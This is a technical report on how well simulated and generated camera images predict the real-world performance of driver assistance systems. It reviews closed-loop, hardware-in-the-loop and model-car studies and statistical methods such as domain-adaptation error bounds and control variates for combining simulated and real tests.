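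Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents GAIA-2 as a tool for simulating both common and rare driving situations. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, followed it with GAIA-3 in December 2025. According to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*, GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International reported Wayve's claims that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results and that only a fifth as many synthetic tests have to be rejected. Neither claim comes with the numbers needed to judge it. A drop in rejections from 50 to 10 per cent and one from 5 to 1 per cent would both fit the second claim, but the first would still leave a test department rejecting one test in ten.

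NVIDIA presents OmniDreams as a way to test driving software in dangerous and rare situations before it reaches the road. NVIDIA has released the model's code and weights, so outside researchers can run their own detectors on its output, which they can't do with Waymo's model.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, states the strictest standard for realism, which is that the system drives in a simulated situation as it would in the same real one. It calls a simulator without this quality useless for assessing performance. *ZYT-World* (2026) adds practical requirements, including that generated images match the geometry and timing of the production cameras, in its case four fisheye and three ordinary ones. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes another model for cameras and lidar, warns that disagreement between the generated sensors can change the car's perception and decisions.

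### Rare events and the limits of the training video

Developers want generated video mostly for rare events, but generators learn from recorded video, which contains few of them. Test drivers usually brake in time to avoid a collision, so most of the risky scenes they record end without one.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured the effect using 100 dashcam videos that end in a collision. The researchers gave two generative models, Vista and GEM, a frame from half a second before each impact and the car's actual path. Vista generated the collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In most of the others, the generated car left the given path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle swerved or vanished. If the other vehicle vanishes during a braking test, the system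 does not need to brake, and the developer records a pass.

A model that the researchers trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving generated the collision in 86 scenes, so the fault lies largely in the training video. It also generated a false crash for 8 per cent of 50 collision-free dashcam clips, compared with 2 per cent for the other two models. Those clips seem to show routine driving, not near misses. Near misses are a harder test, because a model trained on accident videos could turn a successful emergency stop into a collision.

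Generative models produce too narrow a range of outcomes even in ordinary traffic. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models two seconds of real video from each of 200 drives and had each model generate 16 continuations. They then compared quantities such as the distance to the car ahead in the generated videos with what really happened. If the continuations followed the real odds, the real outcome would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 17 values, so it would be the highest or lowest in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8 per cent. It fell outside the generated range in 28 per cent of cases for the best model and 61 per cent for the worst. In one example, the car ahead braked in the real drive but in none of the 16 continuations. A failure rate measured on such videos is a poor guide to the failure rate on the road.

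*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that a model steered towards hazardous scenes may produce scenes that could not happen but still score as dangerous on a crude measure, so success on them does not necessarily reduce real risk.

Waymo addresses the shortage by using Genie 3, which learned from a huge range of video beyond the company's own drives. That should help a model generate an elephant. Without footage of the real event, though, the methods that Lindström and Liang used can't show whether a detector would respond to the generated elephant as it would to a real one. For a child running out at night, a developer can at least film a dummy on a proving ground, generate the same scene, and run the frozen detector on both.

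## Comparing virtual test drives with physical ones

Nearly all the comparisons so far cover only the network's output, such as a box around a pedestrian. For a driver assistance system, the important result is whether the car stops or stays in its lane. A difference between real and synthetic images can change that result or stop mattering once the car steers and brakes.

### How a perception error grows or disappears

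Steering errors can build up quickly. The angle of the front wheels determines how sharply the car turns, turning changes its heading, and the heading carries it sideways. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle δ, the car's distance from its intended path after t seconds is roughly

y = ½ · (v² / L) · tan δ · t²,

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. At 30 km/h, a car with 2.7 m between its axles and an error of 1 degree is 0.2 m off its path after one second, 0.9 m after two and 2.0 m after three. If the error instead alternates between 1 degree to the right and 1 degree to the left every tenth of a second, the car is only 7 cm off after three seconds. The average error is 1 degree in both cases, so a test that averages steering errors over a fixed series of images can't distinguish them.

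In a closed loop, the car's drift also changes the next image, so steering errors can shrink or grow in ways they can't on a fixed recording. A good lane-keeping network steers back to the centre as soon as the lane appears off-centre. A network trained only on images from the middle of the lane may get worse with every frame, because the view looks less and less like its training images.

The effect of a missed detection on braking depends on when it happens. If a detector loses a pedestrian for 0.3 seconds when a car travelling at 50 km/h is still 50 m away, the gap has no effect because it is too early to brake. If the same gap comes when the system is about to brake, 12 m from the pedestrian, braking starts at 7.8 m instead. The car needs 10.7 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. A score based on single images counts both gaps equally.

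### Offline and online tests of the same networks

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often tests on a fixed series of images ("offline") disagree with tests in which the network steers the car ("online"). They ran three networks trained to steer on real video through 90 scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan, varying the road, weather, traffic and surroundings. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and online if the car stayed within about 1 m of the middle of its lane.

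| Network | Same verdict | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 49 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 33 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 36 | 53 | 1 |

The verdicts differed in 152 of the 270 cases, and the offline test was more lenient in 150 of them. In one example the steering error never reached 1 degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the middle of its lane because the small errors added up. The other two cases were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues attribute them to roads too short for the car to drift further. The study therefore offers far more evidence that errors accumulate than that they vanish.

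The networks also drove poorly in this simulator, failing 224 of the 270 online tests. Always predicting failure would therefore have matched the online result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas the offline tests matched it in 44 per cent. Better networks might have produced fewer disagreements between the offline and online tests.

The offline limit was probably too loose as well. Ul Haq and colleagues reasoned that a car pointing 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h moves 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds. But a steering error makes the car's path curve, and if the angle is that of the front wheels, the formula above gives about 4 m in the same time. Halving the limit changed their counts but still left many disagreements.

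Ul Haq and colleagues first checked whether simulated images could replace real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering, and compared each network's average error on the two. The difference averaged 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 0.6 for Komanda and 2.0 for Chauffeur, and they concluded that the simulated images were a reliable alternative. But for Chauffeur, the difference exceeded 2.5 degrees in a third of the pairs, and in all of those the network did worse on the simulated images. A small offline difference is also weak reassurance, because in their online tests errors below 1 degree were enough to take a car out of its lane.

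They then looked for conditions, such as a road type, under which offline testing would be enough. The best rule they found predicted agreement with only 71 per cent accuracy.

### What each set-up leaves untested in the camera

Ul Haq's online tests were software-in-the-loop tests, in which the driving software runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges data with a simulator. Developers can replace more of the simulation with real parts, up to a complete car.

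| Set-up | Real parts | Untested in the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Driving software | Windscreen, lens, sensor, processing hardware |
| Control unit with injected images | Software and the car's control unit | Windscreen, lens, sensor |
| Control unit with a camera facing a screen | The above and the camera | Real brightness, glare and distance |
| Real car, virtual people drawn into the camera image | The above, the vehicle and the road | How the camera would capture those people |
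| Real car, virtual people added to the object list | Vehicle, road, planning and control | Whether the system would detect those people at all |

A software test can pause the simulated world while the network computes, which hides the delays of a real car. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) measured these delays on a miniature car in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The car typically acted on a camera image 59.5 milliseconds after capturing it, but in the slowest 5 per cent of cases it took more than 118.7 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 0.8 m more during the longer delay.

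Hardware-in-the-loop tests use the real control unit, so they include the computing part of this delay. With direct data injection, the simulator sends its images to the unit through the connection that normally carries the camera's signal. The unit processes them at its normal speed, but lens and sensor faults are missing unless the simulator reproduces them.

Pointing the camera at a screen includes the real lens and sensor in the test, but it also introduces errors. A sunlit white wall is very roughly 75 times as bright as an ordinary monitor, so the camera lengthens its exposure, perhaps from 0.12 to 9 milliseconds, and records a sunny scene with settings it would use at dusk. The screen is also too close to be in focus. If the driver assistance camera from the start of this report has an f/2 lens focused on the distance, each point on a screen half a metre away spreads over about 6 pixels,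 while the pedestrian at 55.6 m is only 9 pixels wide. The laboratory needs an additional lens to correct the focus, and that lens becomes part of the camera under test. Night scenes are even harder to reproduce, because a monitor's black areas glow slightly and its white areas are far dimmer than real headlamps.

In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a real car drives on an empty track or a test bench and reacts to virtual traffic. The brakes, the tyres and the dip of the car's nose under braking are real, and nobody is in danger. If the simulator draws a virtual pedestrian into the live camera image, it needs the camera's exact orientation. A half-degree error in the car's pitch shifts the pedestrian by 9 pixels, more than a quarter of the height of a person 55.6 m away. Many tests avoid this problem by adding the pedestrian directly to the object list, but they then assume perfect perception of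 the most important object in the scene.

The names of these set-ups therefore do not reliably show what a test covers. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point and classify each part of a test separately as real or simulated: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's movement and the control unit.

### A model car and its copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a physical car and a simulated one. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale vehicle with a camera, on an 11 m indoor track, and rebuilt the track in Unity from a high-resolution photograph. They matched the simulated camera's field of view, height and frame rate to those of the real one. Three lane-keeping networks then drove at up to 5 km/h.

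One copy of each network learned from 30 laps driven by hand on the real track and another from 30 simulated laps, so the results reflect differences in the training data as well as in the test. The comparison therefore does not show how a network trained in one setting performs in the other without retraining.

All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. Their steering angles in simulation and on the physical track were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the road differed for every network, and the physical car steered less smoothly. If Stocco and colleagues had compared only steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulation matched reality. The physical car could not measure its own position, so they estimated it with a network trained on simulated images that CycleGAN had made to look real. The estimates had an average error of 2.3 cm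 on a track 52 cm wide.

They then made the driving harder by altering the camera images as the car drove, with 19 kinds of fault at five strengths. This gave 285 combinations of network, fault and strength, each driven for one lap in both worlds. The table shows the laps in which the car never left the track.

| Fault added to the images | Laps in each world | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, physical |
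|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression and other loss of detail | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but the simulation underestimated the effects of brightness and blur and slightly overestimated those of the other faults. The real images may already have contained blur and changing light before the artificial faults were added.

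Stocco and colleagues scored each lap from 0 for a clean one to 15 for a car that left the track for good in the first of five sectors. The simulated and physical scores matched in 165 combinations (58 per cent). The physical result was worse in 76 and the simulated one in 44. Two cars that both failed, but in different sectors, counted as a mismatch. The results matched in roughly 85 per cent of the combinations when judged only by whether the car stayed on the track, largely because most of the faults were severe enough to make both cars leave it.

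Clean simulated laps are more important for safety because they can give false confidence. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 of them, and the physical car left the track in 25 cases (29 per cent). The share varied widely between networks, from 16 of 37 for DAVE-2 to 1 of 19 for Epoch, so a developer can't apply the rate measured with one network to another.

They also tested a way to find these cases by running each network many times on the same image, switching off a different random set of its connections each time, and measuring how much the steering angles varied. Repeating on the physical track only the 42 simulated passes with above-average variation would have uncovered 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for a random choice of 42. In all four failures the method missed, the car left the track and could not return. The researchers set the cutoff on the same data they used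 to evaluate it, so it still needs to be tested on new drives.

Deliberate attacks, by contrast, sometimes did more harm in simulation than on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues added a pattern to every frame to push the steering to one side. Of 36 such tests, 20 had the same result in both settings and 16 were worse in simulation. They concluded that developers can run this kind of test in simulation only. However, they computed each pattern from the attacked network's own training images, so the physical and simulated cars probably faced different patterns.

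### What a model car can show about a full-size one

A model car has a real camera, real motors and real delays, and it can crash without hurting anyone. It can also reproduce the geometry of a camera image. At a scale of 1:16, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall at 55.6 m becomes a figure 11 cm tall at 3.5 m, which fills the same part of the image. Fog, headlamps and focus don't scale this way, since a lens must be focused differently for an object at 3.5 m than for one at 55 m, and there is little air in between to scatter light.

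Braking scales even less well. The model should approach the figure at 0.87 m/s, a sixteenth of 50 km/h. If its tyres grip as well as a real car's, it stops in 4 cm, whereas the full-size car's stopping distance, scaled down, would be 67 cm. The full-size car has to start full braking about 0.8 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, but the model can wait until 0.05 seconds before. A perception system that reacts far too late for the road can therefore pass braking tests on a model. Lane keeping at constant speed transfers better, because it depends more on the image and less on the tyres.

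Model cars are useful for finding mistakes in a simulation. Couto and colleagues drove a miniature car around a printed road map of 3.2 by 2.8 m and rebuilt the set-up in the Webots simulator. On the physical map, the car strayed 6.1 cm on average from the ideal route when their small network steered it, compared with 4.7 cm when people did. In the simulator, with the measured lens angle of 58 degrees, the car strayed 35.6 cm under the same network. Widening the simulated lens to 120 degrees cut the error to 3.3 cm.

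Couto and colleagues conclude that the field of view is a major limiting factor. But something else in the simulation must also have worsened the network's driving, because the physical car, whose camera they had calibrated, did far better than its simulated copy with the narrow lens. The appearance of the simulated images may be one cause. In a separate comparison, translating simulated images to look real reduced the error of a network trained on real images from 28.0 to 13.1 cm. The physical and simulated averages also cover different routes, because the small network never completed the most difficult one on the physical map. A developer who saw only the simulated results might have bought a wider lens for the car to fix a problem caused by the simulator.

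### One steering network in a real street

*Cam2Sim* compared two simulated conditions with reference drives on a real street in a full-size car, a modified Volkswagen Passat. The same DAVE-2 network steered in all three conditions, so all were closed-loop. The route was a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA from a recording. The network received CARLA's own images in one simulated condition and images from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction of the same street in the other.

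| | Real street | Gaussian splatting | Plain CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | – |

With the plain images, the car left the road twice and hit a parked car once, always after about 90 to 105 m. A developer who relied on these images would have rejected a network that drove the real street successfully. The appearance of the images probably caused the false alarm, because the road, the parked cars and the vehicle were the same in both simulations. There were only three runs per condition, but the failures all occurred at nearly the same point, so they do not look like random variation.

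In the splatted version, the car avoided the crash but did not drive as it had on the road. It was outside the corridor for two thirds of the route, by 0.49 m on average, and at some point its path differed from the real one by more than 2 m. It also steered more smoothly. The simulated result matches the real one in all three runs if the test criterion is a collision, but in none of them if the criterion is leaving the corridor. Whether a simulation is good enough therefore depends on the test criterion as well as on the images.

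The street was a favourable case because nothing moved except the test car, and the reconstruction came from a recording of the same street, which a car at 20 km/h can follow closely. *Cam2Sim* can't yet reconstruct moving road users, so the comparison doesn't cover emergency braking for pedestrians.

### When simulators disagree with each other

A developer without a test track might compare two simulators instead. According to Stocco and colleagues, Markus Borg and colleagues found little agreement between test results from two simulators and had no physical vehicle to show which was more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this work and two other studies as evidence that simulators can give different results for the same assistance system and also differ from reality. These differences can come from the images, but also from how each program models the tyres or a walking pedestrian.

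When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because they share the same error. In the earlier example, a simulator misses 5 of 20 scenes with a real collision. If a second simulator also misses 5, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the two will have only about one missed collision in common. If both draw pedestrians with too much contrast, they may miss the same 5, and the second simulator then catches none of the collisions the first missed.

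Researchers have tried using several simulators together. The digital siblings method combines the predictions of two simulators, and MultiSim searches for failures across simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the reported benefits do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical tests. The digital siblings were compared with a simulated copy of a model car.

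The same test can also end differently from run to run in a single simulator, because its programs may exchange data with slightly different delays each time. If a car passes a borderline scenario in 70 per cent of runs, two runs will give different results 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A developer who ran the scenario once in each of two simulators could mistake this variation for a difference between them. Physical tests vary too. Stocco and colleagues had to recharge their model car whenever the battery fell below 11.8 volts, because low voltage impaired its driving. Each of their 285 combinations had only one lap in each world, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance. Several laps of each combination in both worlds would show how much variation to expect before attributing a mismatch to the simulation.

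### Where the evidence is thin

The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely trace whether a difference in the images changes the test verdict. They screened 4,195 publications and kept 235 peer-reviewed studies. Of these, 179 (76 per cent) propose a way to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Fifteen of the studies that only propose a remedy include no substantive evaluation of it.

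Most of the studies use only one of the survey's four groups of metrics. A perception score such as AP or image similarity is reported in 107 studies, and 96 report driving behaviour such as speed or path. Only 34 report a safety outcome such as collisions. Of the 61 studies that combine at least two groups, nine combine three or more, and three combine all four. Combining them matters because a better image can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a braking test that was close to the limit.

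The gaps are widest for the systems and set-ups most relevant to camera-based driver assistance. Of the 56 studies of camera perception, 30 reported no physical equipment, although they may have used recorded photographs. Only six of the survey's 235 studies tested automatic emergency braking as a control function. Among the 179 studies with a remedy, 28 put a real car on the road with simulated elements, but only three put a real camera in the loop. Nine studies used small vehicles, and one examined whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size car. The survey excluded industrial reports, so car makers may have better evidence that they have not published in peer-reviewed venues. Outsiders can seldom check the published work, because 80 per cent of the studies released no code, data or other material.

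Lambertenghi and colleagues propose shared sets of paired drives, in which the same system drives the same scenarios in simulation and on the road. Each set would show how often the system passed both, failed both, or passed only one. They want separate figures for routine scenarios and for those near the limit, because easy scenarios raise the overall agreement, as in the example of the 200 street scenes.

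## Statistical methods for carrying synthetic results over to the road

If a frozen pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 2,400 of 20,000 synthetic scenes, its miss rate on such scenes is 12 per cent, give or take half a percentage point. The margin is small because there are many scenes, but the rate on the road could still be 2 or 30 per cent. The synthetic rate helps estimate the real one only if the developer can bound the difference between them. Some methods derive a bound from the synthetic and real images, without labels for the real ones. Others measure the difference on a sample of scenes that exist in both real and synthetic versions.

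### A limit on the real error

The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers that answer yes or no, for example whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. For every classifier h in a chosen family, such as all networks of one design,

real error(h) ≤ synthetic error(h) + ½ d + λ.

The synthetic error is the share of synthetic patches that h gets wrong. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the real patches and some share of the synthetic ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs in the family. Calculating d needs no labels, because it depends only on the classifiers' outputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of real and synthetic error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

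The proof has three steps, in which h* is the classifier that reaches λ:

1. Where h is wrong on a real patch, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The real error of h is therefore at most the real error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on real patches.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on real patches at most ½ d more often than on synthetic ones.
3. On synthetic patches they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two synthetic errors added together.

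The real error is at most the sum of the synthetic error, half the divergence and λ. If these three terms are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.02, the real error is at most 0.42.

### Why the limit is rarely tight enough

The main problem is that d depends on the worst pair in the family. An ordinary pedestrian detector could be paired with a second network that gives the same answers on rendered images but the opposite answers on photographs. Their disagreement rate would be 0 on synthetic images and 1 on real ones, so half of d would be 1 and the formula would allow any real error. Since networks can usually tell the two kinds of image apart, a large family will contain something close to such a pair, and it counts even though nobody would install the second network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that finding the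 worst pair is often computationally intractable.

The developer also has to estimate d from a limited number of images, which adds another term to the limit:

4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each set, δ the accepted risk that the limit is wrong, and v the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. Ben-David and colleagues worked with product reviews and a simple linear classifier with a v of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each set and δ = 0.05, the term is 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 420 million examples from each set, and a modern network is far more flexible than their classifier. They said themselves that their data were much too few for meaningful numbers. They did find that a rough estimate of the distance between two product categories correlated with the accuracy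 lost in moving from one to the other, so the theory can help to rank datasets.

Estimating λ requires labelled real images, and Ben-David and colleagues conceded that a developer who had enough of them would not need to adapt a classifier. They treated λ as negligible for their reviews, but it may not be for synthetic images, because the labelling rules differ from those for real ones. On Virtual KITTI's crowded street, the software labelled nearly twice as many vehicles as the human annotators. If 5 per cent of the patches in each set show a half-hidden car that counts as a car in one set and as background in the other, no classifier can be right about both, and λ is at least 0.05.

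Rosenfeld and Garg tightened the limit by applying it to one network instead of a whole family. They train a "critic" that agrees with the network on the labelled images and disagrees with it as often as possible on the unlabelled ones. If the critic still rarely disagrees on the unlabelled images, the real error is probably low. On 11 image-classification benchmarks, the true error stayed below their limit in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 30 per cent for four methods that only estimate the error. But the limit was off by 15 percentage points on average, which is far too much for a pedestrian detector that should miss at most one person in a hundred. It also held in only 75 per cent of cases for networks trained to make the two sets of images indistinguishable, a common way of adapting networks from synthetic to real images.

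Rosenfeld and Garg's method assumes that the true labels differ from the network's answers no more than the critic's do. The developer can't check this without real labels, but they point out that no limit on the error is possible without some assumption. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) obtains tighter limits by not pushing the critic to disagree on unlabelled images that resemble the labelled ones. If a classifier can recognise every rendered image as rendered, there are no such images and the improvement disappears. Mishra and Liu also set λ to zero.

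### Correcting real tests with simulated ones

A developer who can afford some real tests can use them to measure the difference directly. Suppose n scenes exist in both versions and k further scenes exist only in simulation. If the detector does better on the synthetic copies of the n scenes than on the other k, the n scenes were probably easier than average on the road as well, and the developer should raise the real miss rate accordingly. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applied it to automated vehicles, using only the few most critical variables of each scenario. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used it to combine real and simulated drives. Their estimate of the real average is

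μ = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ βG′ⱼ,

where Fᵢ is the real result in scene i, Gᵢ the simulated result in the same scene, G′ⱼ the simulated result in one of the k further scenes, and β the strength of the correction.

In the example of the 200 street scenes, a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0. The miss rate is 0.10 in both the real and synthetic versions, and β should be about 1/3. If the 20,000 further synthetic scenes have a miss rate of 0.12, the corrected real miss rate is 0.10 + ⅓ · (0.12 − 0.10), or about 0.107.

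The gain is in precision. The variance of the estimate, which describes how much it would scatter if the developer repeated everything with other scenes, is

(Var(F) / n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With far more simulated scenes than real ones, k/(k + n) is close to 1 and the variance shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ². The two versions of the 200 scenes share 8 of their 20 misses, which makes the correlation 1/3. The variance falls by a ninth, or 11 per cent, as if the developer had run 225 real tests. At a correlation of 0.9, which would need about 18 shared misses, it would fall by 81 per cent.

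| Correlation | Shared misses (of 20) | 200 real tests count as | With only 200 further simulated scenes | With β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 225 | 212 | 150 |
| 0.7 | about 15 | 390 | 265 | 333 |
| 0.9 | about 18 | 1,050 | 336 | 1,000 |

The miss rate estimated from the photographs alone is 10 per cent, plus or minus 4.2 points at 95 per cent confidence. The correction narrows the margin to 3.9 points, and a correlation of 0.9 would narrow it to 1.8. For this detector and simulator, 25 more photographs would narrow the margin as much as any number of synthetic scenes.

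The simulator's average can be wrong, because the formula subtracts any constant error. But when each result is either a hit or a miss, a wrong average limits how high the correlation can be. If the detector missed 30 per cent of the synthetic pedestrians, including every one it missed in the photographs, the correlation would be only 0.51, and the 200 tests would count as 270.

The last column of the table describes a simpler version in which β is always 1, so the developer subtracts the simulator's full average error. When the correlation is below 0.5, this is worse than ignoring the simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this version for robot arms and needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials. They also report a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation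 to help, and offer a hedged version that combines the result with an interval from the real trials alone. Their intervals hold for any number of trials and require only that each score has known limits, such as 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator with simulated scenes made by Gaussian splatting.

### Real drives and their reconstructions

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives and simulated reconstructions of them, using the same driving software in both. They had 138 pairs and 781 further simulated runs for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 further runs for curved roads. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. Real and simulated results correlated at more than 0.9 for both measures.

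The variance of the average closest distance fell by 82.9 per cent at intersections and by 69.5 per cent on curved roads. At intersections, the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives instead of 138. The correlation there was 0.995, so the number of simulated runs limited the gain, and an unlimited number would have cut the variance by about 99 per cent.

The correlation is probably this high largely because of the measure used. The gap to the nearest car varies greatly between intersections, and a reconstruction puts the other cars where they were in the recording. The results therefore do not show that the simulator would reproduce a failure to detect a pedestrian.

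In another experiment, Luo and colleagues measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials and their simulated copies. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3 per cent. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, and its variance ended up about 6 per cent below that of the 200 real trials alone. Luo and colleagues say that matching this without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, the figure should be closer to 6 per cent.

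### Choosing the scenes to test for real

The formula assumes that the developer draws the real test scenes at random from the same mix as the simulated ones, but test departments prefer to use track time on scenes that look dangerous. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, the simulator showed 64 collisions, of which 15 were real. If the developer tests only those 64 scenes on the track, the simulator overstates their collision rate by 49/64, or 77 percentage points. Subtracting that from the simulated rate of 6.4 per cent for all 1,000 scenes gives an estimate of minus 70 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

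The developer can still favour the suspicious scenes as long as every scene has a known chance of selection and each result is weighted by the inverse of that chance. For example, they could test all 64 simulated collisions and a random 64 of the 936 simulated passes, and count each scene from the second group about 15 times. Luo and colleagues mention this kind of weighting as future work, since real driving data often over-represent interesting situations.

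The two sets also need the same mix of conditions. If the paired scenes were all recorded by day and half of the further simulated scenes are at night, the extra night-time misses make the paired scenes look unusually easy, and the formula raises the estimated daytime miss rate. And n has to count independent scenes, not neighbouring video frames.

### Images generated from the labels of real scenes

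Pairs require a synthetic copy of every real test scene, and building one by hand takes time. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, let a generator make the copies from labels:

1. They took the label maps of real Cityscapes images.
2. A generator called vid2vid, trained on Cityscapes, turned each map into a new street image in the same style.
3. They ran a frozen segmentation network on the real and the generated images and compared its scores image by image.
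4. They then had CARLA produce label maps of new scenes, and the same generator turned those into images too.

They reasoned that a simulator's label maps resemble real ones far more closely than its pictures resemble photographs, so if results carry over from the generated copies to the real images, they should also carry over from the generated CARLA scenes.

The correlation between real and generated mIoU per image was 0.40 for the 500 labelled images and 0.46 for a larger set of 15,000. For cars and people it was about 0.7. Using the scores for people in the control-variate formula would roughly halve the variance, whereas using the overall scores would reduce it by 16 to 21 per cent. Some of the correlation may come from size alone, because a network labels large, close pedestrians more accurately in any kind of image. Other networks labelled the 15,000 images, and one of them is closely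 related to the network under test, so the two may share mistakes.

Rosenzweig and colleagues then checked whether the network made the same kinds of error on real and generated images. They trained a set of simple rules to tell, from the network's output alone, whether the input was real or generated. The rules were highly accurate, and more so when given only the network's errors. Real and generated inputs were no harder to tell apart for classes with similar scores in both versions, so similar scores did not mean similar mistakes.

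The network's mIoU was 0.196 on the new CARLA scenes, about 0.07 lower than on the generated Cityscapes images. The drop could have been due to harder scenes or to label maps unlike any the generator had learned from, and there were no photographs of these scenes to test which.

### Predicting the simulation's error in untested scenarios

Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, modelled the error of a simulation instead of correcting an average. They tested a lane-keeping system in bends, both on a German motorway and a federal road, and in a simulation that included some real hardware. For each run, they recorded the smallest distance between the car's outer edge and a lane line, and the car failed if it reached the line.

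They drove 17 scenarios in both worlds, each with a different combination of speed and sideways acceleration, and repeated every one at least twice. For each scenario they compared the whole distribution of real distances with the simulated one, and recorded separately how far the simulation had erred towards looking safer and towards looking more dangerous. They then fitted a straight-line relationship for each kind of error:

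error = w₀ + w₁ · speed + w₂ · sideways acceleration.

They used this to predict the error in 62 further scenarios that they ran only in simulation. To each prediction they added a margin for the scatter around the fitted line, and this margin widens with distance from the tested scenarios. For example, if the simulated car stays 0.20 m from the lane marking, the predicted error is 0.01 m and the margin is 0.02 m, subtracting both gives a cautious estimate of 0.17 m, and the car passes.

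The simulation erred almost entirely on the cautious side. It usually put the car 0.1 to 0.3 m closer to the line than the real one, and its largest error in the other direction was 0.04 m. The real car passed 16 of the 17 scenarios and the simulated car 10, so at least six of the simulated failures were false alarms. The simulated car passed 30 of the 62 further scenarios, and allowing for the error changed only one result among the 62. The method protects against false confidence, but it does not remove the false alarms. Riedmaier and colleagues did not drive the 62 scenarios on the road, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

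Speed and sideways acceleration also affect a car's path gradually, so a straight line can describe their effect. Camera errors can change abruptly. In Reway and colleagues' test hall, the error was below 10 per cent by day and at night but 335 per cent in fog, which a line fitted to the day and night results would not have predicted.

### Rare failures and conditions nobody has recorded

Failures on the road are much rarer than in these examples. Suppose a braking system fails in one of 10,000 pedestrian scenes and the developer runs 200 paired tests. There is a 98 per cent chance that no real test fails. All the real results are then identical, and the best β calculated from them is zero. The formula therefore gives a failure rate and a variance of zero, however many failures the simulator has produced. If β is fixed at 1 and the simulated copies of the 200 scenes show no failure either,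 the estimate is the simulator's uncorrected failure rate. Showing from real tests alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A good simulator could reduce that number, but the developer would need real failures to measure how well simulated and real results correlate.

Random checks of simulated passes have the same difficulty. If the developer tests 64 of the 936 passes in the example of 1,000 scenes, the sample has a 70 per cent chance of containing none of the 5 collisions that the simulator missed.

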